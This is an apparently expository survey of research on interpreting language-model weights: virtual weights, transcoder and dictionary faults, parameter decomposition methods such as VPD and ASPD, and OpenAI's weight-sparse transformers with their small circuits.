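Suppose s and w are both 1 and the model gives the token a probability of 0.5. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.62 when that token comes next and lowers it by 0.38 when a different token does. The helpfulness is therefore 0.12 if the token comes next half the time, and −0.08 if it comes next only 30 per cent of the time. Because one weight can help on some predictions and hurt on others, Turner and colleagues needed about a billion tokens of text to estimate these averages.

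### Completing ACETYLCHOLINE

The example with "IN" comes from the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the model has to predict the final "E". The model predicts "E" because all three routes to the output give it a fairly high score, although none scores it highest. The direct route gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention route to "ely" and the MLP route to "ATION".

The weight from "IN" to "utions" can only do harm, because "utions" never comes next and any probability it gets is taken from the correct token. The harm is small because other parts of the model reliably lower the score of "utions". The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, the top results were plausible capitalised endings, with "T" first and "E" second.

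A feature's largest weights were sometimes helpful. For a feature for Chinese text, they led to the first bytes of Chinese characters. But for a feature for word endings in French and other European languages, they led to pieces of Arabic script.

A third feature shows how several weights can be misleading together. It activates on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. The sum is roughly constant, so position has little effect on when the feature activates. The informative weights are the negative ones from spaces and other blank characters. Attention sends the feature a similar signal on line breaks and on blanks, and the negative weights usually keep it inactive on blanks.

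### How many weights are left?

Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size across the model. Effectiveness distinguished them better than size did. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and in each family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one in the sample. Weights of moderate effectiveness were a mix of both kinds.

Turner and colleagues then removed the least effective weights and measured the loss on new text, which had been 3.38 nats:

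| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights did far more damage at every level of removal. But removing 85 per cent still leaves about 50 million weights, compared with 2.9 million in the original model. Keeping only 1 per cent, which is roughly the original number, badly hurt performance.

They also estimated the average helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights, and 47.6 per cent of the estimates were positive. Many were too close to zero for the sign to be certain. Even when they counted only the clear cases, tens of per cent of the weights were helpful, so tens of millions would remain to be interpreted.

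Counting the helpful weights treats tiny and large benefits alike. In the sample, the total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm of the others, although the two groups were similar in number. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4 per cent of the weights, or about 8 million, provide 90 per cent of the total benefit, and that 13.6 per cent, or about 45 million, provide 99 per cent. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so removing many together could have a different effect.

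Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would leave a much shorter list of helpful weights, and suspect that the basis is the problem. Suppose 1,000 tokens can end a word and 1,000 can begin one. A rule that word endings lead to word beginnings then takes a million connections between tokens, but only one between a feature for endings and a feature for beginnings. They propose looking for a basis in which nearly all the weights are useless or harmful, leaving a short list of helpful ones.

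The evidence comes from one very small model, whose loss was still falling when training stopped. Some of the transcoder's features were polysemantic, the attention heads probably were too, and the scores ignored the transcoder's error. None of this affects the example of "IN" and "utions", because that connection runs directly between two tokens. Even in this small model, helpfulness took too much computation to calculate for every weight, and neither score scales easily to the largest models.

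### Problems with feature dictionaries

In larger models, virtual weights depend much more on whether the dictionary contains the right features. One known fault is feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides a general concept into many narrow ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and larger dictionaries had even narrower features. In absorption, a related fault, a specific feature takes over part of a general one, so that the general feature represents something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

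Ameisen and colleagues reply that concepts exist at several levels of detail, and that a narrow feature may still be meaningful. They group similar features by hand, which they admit is laborious and probably loses information. They hope that dictionaries with both general and specific features will do better. Bushnaq and colleagues, at the AI company Goodfire, argue that decomposing the parameters instead of the activations should avoid splitting altogether.

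Dictionaries also leave out part of the computation. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of the 18-layer model with their best transcoder, the modified model's top prediction matched the original's on only half of a set of test prompts.

They add the missing part back as "error nodes" in each attribution graph. The outputs then match exactly, but the origin of the error nodes is unexplained. When a request for malicious code was written in scrambled letters, almost everything on the scrambled words was error, so they could not trace why the model refused.

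The defence of a partial account is that it can still make correct predictions. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time and found a correlation of 0.72 between the actual effects on later features and those predicted from the graphs. In a separate test, they disturbed the activations of both the original model and its replacement. The two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

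A dictionary can also reproduce a network's activations by a different method from the network's own. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that cross-layer transcoders can turn a calculation with several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. If a feature already writes a vector of length 1 to one layer, writing another to a later layer raises the combined length to √2, an increase of only about 0.41. A separate feature for the later layer would add 1. The penalty therefore favors skipping the intermediate step, even if the network does not skip it.

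It is also unclear how many transcoder features correspond to anything in the network. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the features of 13 publicly available transcoders with the neurons of the original models. In late layers, features that closely matched a single neuron accounted for a large share of all feature activity, often more than half. Other features varied more from one training run to another. In dictionaries of about 32,000 features, some 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons.

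Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced MLPs with their own most active neurons, followed by one trained matrix. The resulting models matched the original models' predictions more closely than models with transcoders did, although the transcoders reproduced the MLPs' outputs more accurately. This partly challenges the common view that neurons are a poor basis. At their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but at weaker activations they were harder to interpret. Transcoders were also much better at representing specific two-word phrases. For 75.6 per cent of the phrases tested, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself, while the best neuron did so for almost none.

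If a feature appears in only one training run, its virtual weights also appear only in that run. Two researchers could then list different connections for the same network, even though its own weights had not changed.

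## Can the weights be split into parts that each do one job?

Instead of training a second network on the activations, parameter decomposition works on the weights themselves. It rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. A matrix with four weights is enough to show the idea:

| | Original matrix | Sum part | Difference part |
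|---|---|---|---|
| First row | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Second row | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Output for the input (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Output for the input (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |

The sum part responds to the total of the two input numbers, and the difference part responds to the difference between them. The input (1, 1) uses only the sum part, (1, −1) uses only the difference part, and an input like (3, 1) uses both.

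Every weight in the original matrix is the sum of a contribution from each part. The 2 in the top left corner, for example, is 1.5 from the sum part plus 0.5 from the difference part. Pruning therefore cannot separate the two jobs. If we zero the two smaller weights, the 1s, the outputs become (2, 2) and (2, −2), both wrong. If we instead subtract the difference part, all four weights change, but (1, 1) still gives (3, 3).

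Each part is a rank-one matrix, defined by a read vector and a write vector. It takes the dot product of the input with the read vector and multiplies the write vector by the result. The sum part has the read vector (1, 1) and the write vector (1.5, 1.5). The difference part has the read vector (1, −1) and the write vector (0.5, −0.5). Researchers call a rank-one part of a network's weight matrix a parameter subcomponent.

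The same matrix can be split in many other ways. We could put its first row in one part and its second row in another, but then the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) would each need both parts. If the data contained only the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), splitting the matrix by columns would be best. The right split therefore depends on both the weights and the inputs the network receives.

Singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, would find the sum and difference parts of this matrix automatically. But it never produces more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, and a network with superposition may need more. It also doesn't account for the data or what later layers do with the output.

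### Four requirements

Bushnaq and colleagues train their parts to meet four requirements:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- The remaining parts can be removed in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

The third requirement rules out adding extra parts just so that each input needs fewer of them. Suppose a matrix copies its two-number input unchanged, and the data contain the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The correct split has one part for each coordinate, so the diagonal input (0.71, 0.71) needs two parts. If we added a third part just for that input, every input would need only one part, and the outputs would still be exact if we switched on only the matching part. But if the diagonal part also stays on when the input is (1, 0), it adds (0.5,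 0.5), and the output becomes (1.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0).

At the extreme, a misleading split could have a separate part for every training example. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this would be a giant lookup table, which someone could build without looking inside the network. The third requirement rules it out, because the parts for other examples would ruin the output if left on. This requirement also means that two parts that cancel each other both count as needed, since removing either one alone changes the output.

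If a split meets the requirement, explanations of single inputs can be combined. Suppose one set of parts is enough to produce the right output for a sentence about brackets, and another set is enough for a sentence about pronouns. Switching on both sets should then still give the right output for both. In principle, researchers could build up an explanation of the whole network this way.

### Three versions of the method

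Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025. Each part was a complete set of weights for the network, so a hundred parts took a hundred times the memory. APD used gradients to estimate which parts mattered most for a given input. It then ran the network again with only the top few parts and trained them to reproduce the original output.

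*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD, June 2025) replaced the full-size parts with rank-one subcomponents and the gradient estimates with a second network that learns to predict which subcomponents are necessary for each input. SPD tests these predictions by removing random amounts of the subcomponents predicted to be unnecessary. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied SPD to a toy transformer that continues repeated sequences and to a single layer of GPT-2 small. It also describes a related method, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which splits the gradients for individual examples instead of the weights.

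Goodfire published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) in May 2026. Its main change is that an optimiser now searches for the most damaging combination of removals, because random removals can miss serious faults. For example, the method might label 100 parts as unnecessary for an input when 50 of them each add 0.1 to a logit and the other 50 each subtract 0.1. Removing a random fraction of each part usually shifts the logit by less than 0.6, because the effects mostly cancel. Removing only the 50 that subtract raises it by 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random removals alone, they found combinations of removals that made the network do worse than guessing.

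### Importance values, masks and losses

At every token position, VPD's second network gives each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that removing the subcomponent would change the output, and a value of 0 means that it is safe to remove. The importance sets the range of a mask m, the number that multiplies the subcomponent:

m = g + (1 − g) × r, with r anywhere between 0 and 1.

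If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. If g is 0.8, the mask can take any value from 0.8 to 1. In the four-weight example, on the input (1, 1), the sum part has an importance of 1 and the difference part 0. The output is (3, 3) whatever the difference part's mask is, so these importance values are correct.

VPD adjusts the subcomponents and the importance network together to lower a weighted sum of five losses.

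**Random masks.** VPD picks r at random and measures the KL divergence between the original network's predictions and those of the masked network.

For **adversarial masks**, the measure is the same, but gradient ascent chooses r to maximize the divergence. The search takes three steps per training step and continues from where it last stopped, because restarting each time would take too much computation.

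The **importance loss** sums g^p over all subcomponents, where g is a subcomponent's importance and p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss when p is 2, but about 0.4 when p is 0.4. By the end of training, the loss is closer to a count of the subcomponents with importance above zero.

**Frequency.** Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some subcomponents did two unrelated jobs, one when the input matched the read vector and another when it pointed the opposite way. Splitting such a subcomponent in two doesn't lower the importance loss, because one half or the other is still on whenever the original was. The frequency loss therefore penalizes each use more heavily when a subcomponent is used often. A subcomponent needed at 8 tokens in a batch adds 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25. Two subcomponents needed at 4 tokens each add 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 19,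 so splitting lowers the frequency loss.

The subcomponents may not add up exactly to the original matrix. VPD keeps the remainder as an extra part, always gives it an importance of 0, and penalises its size.

Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that these are the best choices. They say no principled measure of a part's simplicity exists, and that being rank-one and being rarely needed are only stand-ins for simplicity.

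### Decomposing a small language model

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. They left the embedding matrix alone and split the other 24 matrices, which hold about 28 million weights. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but the network used only 9,972. An average token position needed 205, or about 2 per cent of those in use.

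Splitting the weights does not make the network smaller. Each subcomponent of an attention matrix has 1,536 numbers and each subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 3,840, so the 9,972 subcomponents in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, about as many as the original matrices. An individual input involves far fewer numbers, since 205 subcomponents contain fewer than 800,000 in total.

The table shows how well the network predicted new text with different subcomponents switched on and the rest left out. The last column gives the share of its original training the network had completed when it reached the same loss.

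| Subcomponents switched on | Loss (nats) | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Each one multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A rise in loss from 2.71 to 3.02 lowers the typical probability of the correct token from about 6.7 to 4.9 per cent. This rise matters because the last small improvements in loss take up most of a training run. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their figures with a sparse autoencoder that recovered 10 per cent when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. They acknowledge that the comparison is rough, because the two models may have had very different amounts of training for their size.

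The network also did better with random amounts of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents than with none of them, so together they still contribute something to its predictions.

The adversarial test is harder. Here the search starts afresh for each batch and takes more steps than it does in training:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
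| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For scale, Bushnaq and colleagues report a divergence of about 67 when they set all the matrices to zero. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8 nats. So after 160 steps, the search had found removals that made the network much worse than uniform guessing, even though it could remove only what VPD had marked as unneeded.

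### Meanings, splitting and attention

Parts that give a good reconstruction may still be hard for people to understand. To test how understandable VPD's subcomponents were, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. When the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders.

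The researchers also replaced all four MLPs with either transcoders or VPD's subcomponents, and VPD gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts. This comparison favoured VPD because it was trained to match the network's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer's activations. When all the methods had the same objectives, the advantage disappeared, although VPD performed better when the test differed from the training objective.

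VPD had less of a problem with feature splitting than transcoders did. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times the original capacity, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, counted slightly differently. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This supports the argument that removing parts in any combination discourages needlessly narrow ones, at least in this network.

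Attention layers have been difficult for methods based on activations. VPD takes a new approach by splitting the query and key matrices into subcomponents. Because an attention score is the product of a query and a key, this also splits the score into a sum of contributions, one for each pair of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent. Some key subcomponents in the model's second layer have clear triggers. One responds to "it", and another to words such as "there" that often come before a form of "to be".

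One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent in that layer are important on 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens, respectively. They interact most strongly when the tokens are close together, so they seem to direct attention to recent tokens. One head in the layer shows this behaviour most clearly, but the two subcomponents also have substantial weights in other heads, where they interact in the same pattern. The job is apparently done by a pair of subcomponents that several heads share, although most researchers would attribute it to a single head.

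### The princess and her crown

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserved this one prediction under both random and adversarial removals. Their search left 150, and they drew a graph of how these influence one another.

Two routes to the prediction "her" stand out. One starts at "princess", where subcomponents in the first MLP respond to words associated with women. An attention layer then copies this information to the next position, "lost". Removing the subcomponent that writes it there changed the model's top prediction to "his". The other route starts at "lost", where subcomponents in a later MLP respond to verbs and raise the scores of pronouns that could follow them.

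The researchers then repeated the search, switching off everything outside the graph instead of using random or adversarial removals. This left only six subcomponents, nearly all of them on the same two routes.

| Probability of "her" | 150 subcomponents | 6 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else off | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random amounts of everything else | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial amounts of everything else | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

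The small graph is easy to read, gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does, and still works when "lady" replaces "princess". Its six subcomponents are enough to produce the word, but they do not account for how the model arrives at it, because the graph leaves out the parts of the network that suppress competing predictions. With those parts missing, the adversarial search could drive the probability of "her" almost to zero.

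A second example shows that a graph of this kind can wrongly predict the effect of removing part of the model. In the sequence "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. When the researchers removed the second attention layer's output subcomponents at "v" from the full model, the probability fell to 0.015. When they removed them from the graph and kept everything outside it switched off, the probability stayed at about 1. Someone relying on that test would conclude that the attention layer was irrelevant. With adversarial removals, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the 0.015 measured in the full model.

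Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same fault affects much of the research that looks for circuits by switching off everything else. Their examples come from one small model, but they fit the earlier evidence that a search for a subnetwork can find one that performs better than the full network.

The larger graph is incomplete too. Adversarial removals still lowered the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443, and the researchers did not try to explain most of the 150 subcomponents. One subcomponent on the route from "princess" responds to both women's names and scientific text, so it apparently does more than one job. A graph for "The prince lost" had 160 subcomponents, 95 of which appeared at the same positions in the princess graph. Without adversarial removals, the search on "The prince lost" also left only six subcomponents. Four of these carry information from "prince" to "lost", and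 they are active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only those six subcomponents, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model predicts "his" by default unless there is evidence for another word.

### Editing one subcomponent

If a subcomponent does a single job, changing its write vector should change only that job. In the four-weight example, we could replace the difference part's write vector, (0.5, −0.5), with (0, 1). The matrix then has the rows (1.5, 1.5) and (2.5, 0.5), so all four weights change. The input (1, 1) still gives (3, 3), but (1, −1) now gives (0, 2).

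Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons elsewhere. They replaced its write vector with one that strongly raises the score of the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked without further training, but it had some side effects on other text.

For comparison, they used a common technique called LoRA to train a small addition to the same matrix that would make the same change. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the text near emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed text elsewhere more. With 947 examples, it did better on both measures. The researchers say they picked this task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The edit is good evidence that they understood what this subcomponent does, but it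 doesn't show how many others would be as easy to change.

### How much robustness is enough?

The failure after 160 steps of adversarial search is the most obvious objection to these results. If a hard-to-find combination of removals can break the network, the subcomponents marked as unneeded are still needed to some degree.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness is too strict a requirement. In a network with superposition, every inactive mechanism adds a little interference, and these effects normally cancel. A search with unlimited freedom could remove all the interference of one sign, as in the example with 100 parts, and break even a correct decomposition. They therefore make the search use the same choices for a whole batch of texts, which stops it from exploiting accidents in a single text. They suggest that a decomposition needs to withstand only the removals that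 researchers might want to make.

This is reasonable, but nobody has worked out how much divergence is acceptable. A divergence of 25 could come from harmless interference or from a mistake in the decomposition, and we can't tell which from the number alone. The researchers think much greater robustness is possible, and they are unsure whether the present level is enough to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole network.

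Another limitation is that we can't compute the model's output from the graphs alone. The strength of each connection comes from a gradient, so it describes how one subcomponent affects another on one particular input. In the four-weight example, the parts are enough to compute the output because it is just their sum. But in a real MLP, the subcomponents' contributions combine in nonlinear neurons, where one contribution can change the effect of another. Preliminary measurements suggest that these interactions may be simpler than they could have been.

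### Larger models and rival methods

The results above all come from VPD's developers. Cao and colleagues, at the University of Florida, tested both VPD and their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), on one weight matrix from each of three larger models. They used the same kind of odd-one-out test, in which guessing scores 20 per cent.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
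|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| VPD, also trained to match the matrix's own output | 43% | 25% | 24% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |

In the two larger models, VPD's subcomponents were about as hard to interpret as random collections of text. Removing the subcomponents that most affected a chosen feature was no more precise than removing random ones. In Qwen-3-8B, the same edit with ASPD was 6.7 times as precise as a random edit.

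Cao and colleagues think VPD struggles because it learns mainly from the network's final output, which is many layers away from the matrix being split. However, they are promoting a competing method, and they used the same sparsity penalty for VPD in all three models. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that this setting is one of the most sensitive and often needs tuning. Cao and colleagues also tried adjusting the penalty automatically and report that their conclusions held. Their test is a serious warning about VPD's ability to scale, but it isn't conclusive, because nobody without a stake in either method has repeated it.

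ASPD pairs each rank-one part with a feature of a sparse autoencoder, and the part is active exactly when its feature is. It trains the active parts to reproduce the matrix's output, but it doesn't require all the parts to add up to the matrix or to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues left out those two conditions because they had mixed or harmful effects in their tests, but the conditions also connect VPD's parts to the network's own weights. If the data contained only inputs like (1, 1), the sum part alone would satisfy ASPD's training, whereas VPD would at least record the missing difference part as a remainder. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their framework, so doubts about whether transcoders compute their outputs the way the network does may also apply to ASPD.

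Cao and colleagues also checked ASPD against a mechanism that other researchers had mapped in 2022. In a sentence like "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to", GPT-2 small predicts "Anna", and the earlier work identified the attention heads responsible. Cao and colleagues split all 72 of the model's attention and MLP matrices into 442,368 parts and found some that match the known roles of these heads. For example, one head attends to the repeated name so that later heads can avoid predicting it. Removing one query part and one key part from its weights largely suppressed that attention. Some parts were broader than expected, such as one for any token that follows a name, and several similar parts remain only partly understood.

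*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (August 2026) factors each matrix into units that read from only a few inputs and write to only a few outputs, whereas VPD's read and write vectors can involve all of them. The paper tests the method on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B and reports a better balance between the cost and quality of circuits than trained sparse replacements gave. A version that used only the weights, with no data, also found useful units. Based on comparisons with ordinary singular value decomposition and a random factorisation, the paper attributes the benefit to the sparse connections and not to factoring alone. Cao and colleagues consider the method's interpretability limited. A unit with few connections is easier to trace through a network, but it may still do several jobs.

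## Can a network be trained so that its individual weights are readable?

Researchers can restrict a network's connections during training, rather than rewriting its weights afterward, so that it has to learn everything with very few connections. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this for the November 2025 paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

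### Zeros at every training step

Gao and colleagues trained transformers much like GPT-2 on Python code written by larger language models. Most had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at the start and gradually lowered the number kept over the first half of training.

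A weight set to zero can become nonzero again. The program still calculates a slope for it, and if a single step makes it larger than the smallest weight in use, the program keeps it and zeroes the other. For example, if the smallest weight in use is 0.002, a weight that moves from 0 to 0.003 replaces it. Training therefore determines which connections the network uses as well as how strong they are.

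One part of the model is still dense, a table that holds a score for every possible pair of consecutive tokens, or about 4 million numbers for a vocabulary of 2,048. With this table, the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs, and the meaning of each entry is obvious. The researchers also set three-quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the network, because they found that this helped on top of the sparse weights. Some of the models' clarity may therefore come from sparse activations.

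### Zeros during training and after it

Pruning removes weights from a computation that the network has already learned. If weights are instead set to zero during training, the network can learn a different computation that works without them.

The earlier example matrix, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), triples the sum of its two inputs and leaves their difference unchanged. Pruning could not separate these two operations. But if the matrix is limited to two nonzero weights from the start of training, the preceding layers can learn to supply the sum and the difference as separate numbers. The matrix then needs only a weight of 3 to triple the sum and a weight of 1 to leave the difference unchanged.

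In a dense network both arrangements have the same loss, so the loss alone doesn't push training towards the second. The limit on nonzero weights rules out the first. Gao and colleagues expected this kind of limit to discourage a network from spreading one concept over many dimensions, because each neuron can read from only a few.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned a trained image classifier with Wanda and then retrained it, but this did not reduce the number of nodes needed to reproduce its decisions. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a small set of nodes that reproduced the model's decisions about that class. These sets contained 15 per cent of all nodes on average in the intact model, and were between 0.57 and 0.84 percentage points larger after pruning removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights. They contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed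 weights throughout the network.

After pruning, the neurons fell into more distinct groups, with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between them, but the network's decisions were no simpler. The comparison with OpenAI's models is indirect because Zhang worked with photographs and kept at least a tenth of the weights, whereas OpenAI's sparsest models have only a thousandth of theirs.

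### A circuit for closing quotation marks

To measure how readable their models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, in each of which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. A circuit's nodes are single neurons, single coordinates of an attention head's queries, keys and values, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between those nodes.

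The search gives every node a mask that is on or off. A node that is off stays fixed at its average activation over the training data. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to lower the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. The researchers accept a circuit if its loss is 0.15 nats, or a typical probability of 86 per cent for the right answer. The search doesn't change the model's weights, but the researchers rescale the circuit's final logits and are unsure whether that step is principled.

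For a sparse and a dense model with similar losses on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. One of the simplest decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, to match the mark that opened it. It works in three steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One, the detector, is positive for both kinds of mark. The other, the classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
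2. An attention head near the end of the network uses the detector's signal as its key and the classifier's as its value. Its query is roughly the same positive number every time, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the classifier's signal to the last token, where it raises the score of the matching mark.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the opening mark gets an attention score of 6 and 20 other tokens each get 0. Softmax gives the mark e⁶ ÷ (e⁶ + 20), or 95 per cent, of the attention. If the classifier's value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for anything else, the head outputs 0.95 for a double mark and −0.95 for a single one. The sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

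The whole circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 edges, and each of the nine weights has a clear role in the procedure. Those leading into the detector, for example, connect it to the dimensions in which the embeddings represent the two kinds of mark. The model could still do the task when the researchers kept only the circuit, but it failed when they removed only the circuit.

The four main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the network in total, so 32 of them play no part in the task. Some of the components kept the same meaning across all the training text, but others did not. The researchers interpreted two more circuits by hand, spending about a day on each of the three, and found more loose ends:

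| Task | Neurons and attention coordinates described | Their connections to the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a quotation mark | 4 | 41 |
| Remembering whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 | 100 |
| Counting nested brackets | 6 | 283 |

The description for the bracket task also leaves out 59 minor components with another 1,217 connections. The researchers chose all three circuits because they looked simple.

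### Predicting a mistake

The bracket circuit nevertheless passed a demanding test. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. Gao and colleagues found that one attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. A later head compares this average with a threshold. If the average is above the threshold, the model predicts two closing brackets.

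Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 100 give 0.02, less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. If the model counts this way, it should close only one bracket after a long nested list. The full model, with nothing removed, made this mistake. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused the opposite error, making the model close two brackets after a flat list. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, which hints that they count in a similar way.

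### The cost of sparse weights

In a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues improved both by widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes this problem as unresolved.

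The greater obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. As with pruned networks, graphics chips process scattered weights inefficiently. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. According to *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), which is mainly about sparse activations, standard software for sparse operations is often slower than the dense version even though it does less arithmetic.

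Gao and colleagues expect to improve on their training methods, but they argue that sparse models can never match dense ones in efficiency. Even a purpose-built chip would need extra wiring to deliver each weight separately. They therefore hope to make an interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, rather than build the most capable models this way, and to look in it for patterns that also occur in dense models.

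They also tried to link the two kinds of model directly by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Before every attention and MLP layer, they placed a "bridge" that converts each model's activations at that point into the other's. In part of the training, they ran the first layers of one model followed by the remaining layers of the other, and trained this hybrid to match the dense model's predictions.

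In one test, the researchers gave both models a string that began with a double quotation mark. They changed one coordinate in the sparse model to the value it would have after a single quotation mark, then used the bridge to translate this change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

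These results show that a readable signal in the sparse model corresponds to a usable direction in the dense model's activations. They provide less evidence about the dense model's weights. The training encourages the two models to agree at each bridge, but between bridges they may reach the same activations by different calculations. Both models had only four layers, and the researchers call the work preliminary.

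### Do the circuits match the network?

A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the main experiments in 2026 on models trained on simple English stories. On two tasks that involved choosing a pronoun, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable.

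The researcher then ran the search on a nonsense task. The circuit had to continue a sentence such as "when Leo went home" with "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. No story would teach a model to do this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 per cent accurate. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", needed only about 10. That difference is some reassurance, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit for a nonsense task. As with the masks on random networks, the search had apparently created a function that the full network never performed.

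Some nodes changed their roles when the search removed the others. One node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit. Another appeared to classify questions in the circuit but did not in the full model. In a pronoun circuit, a head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every token. It still worked because the remaining value coordinates were active almost only on names, so the other tokens contributed almost nothing to the average.

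The clearest failure was on new inputs. In prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model should predict "him", matching the first name. The two names always had opposite genders during the search, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. The two rules give different answers on "when Leo was at the store, Jose urged". The full model was right on 81 per cent of such same-gender prompts, so it could not have been using the second rule. Of 100 runs of the search, 77 produced circuits that reached the required loss, but many of these circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

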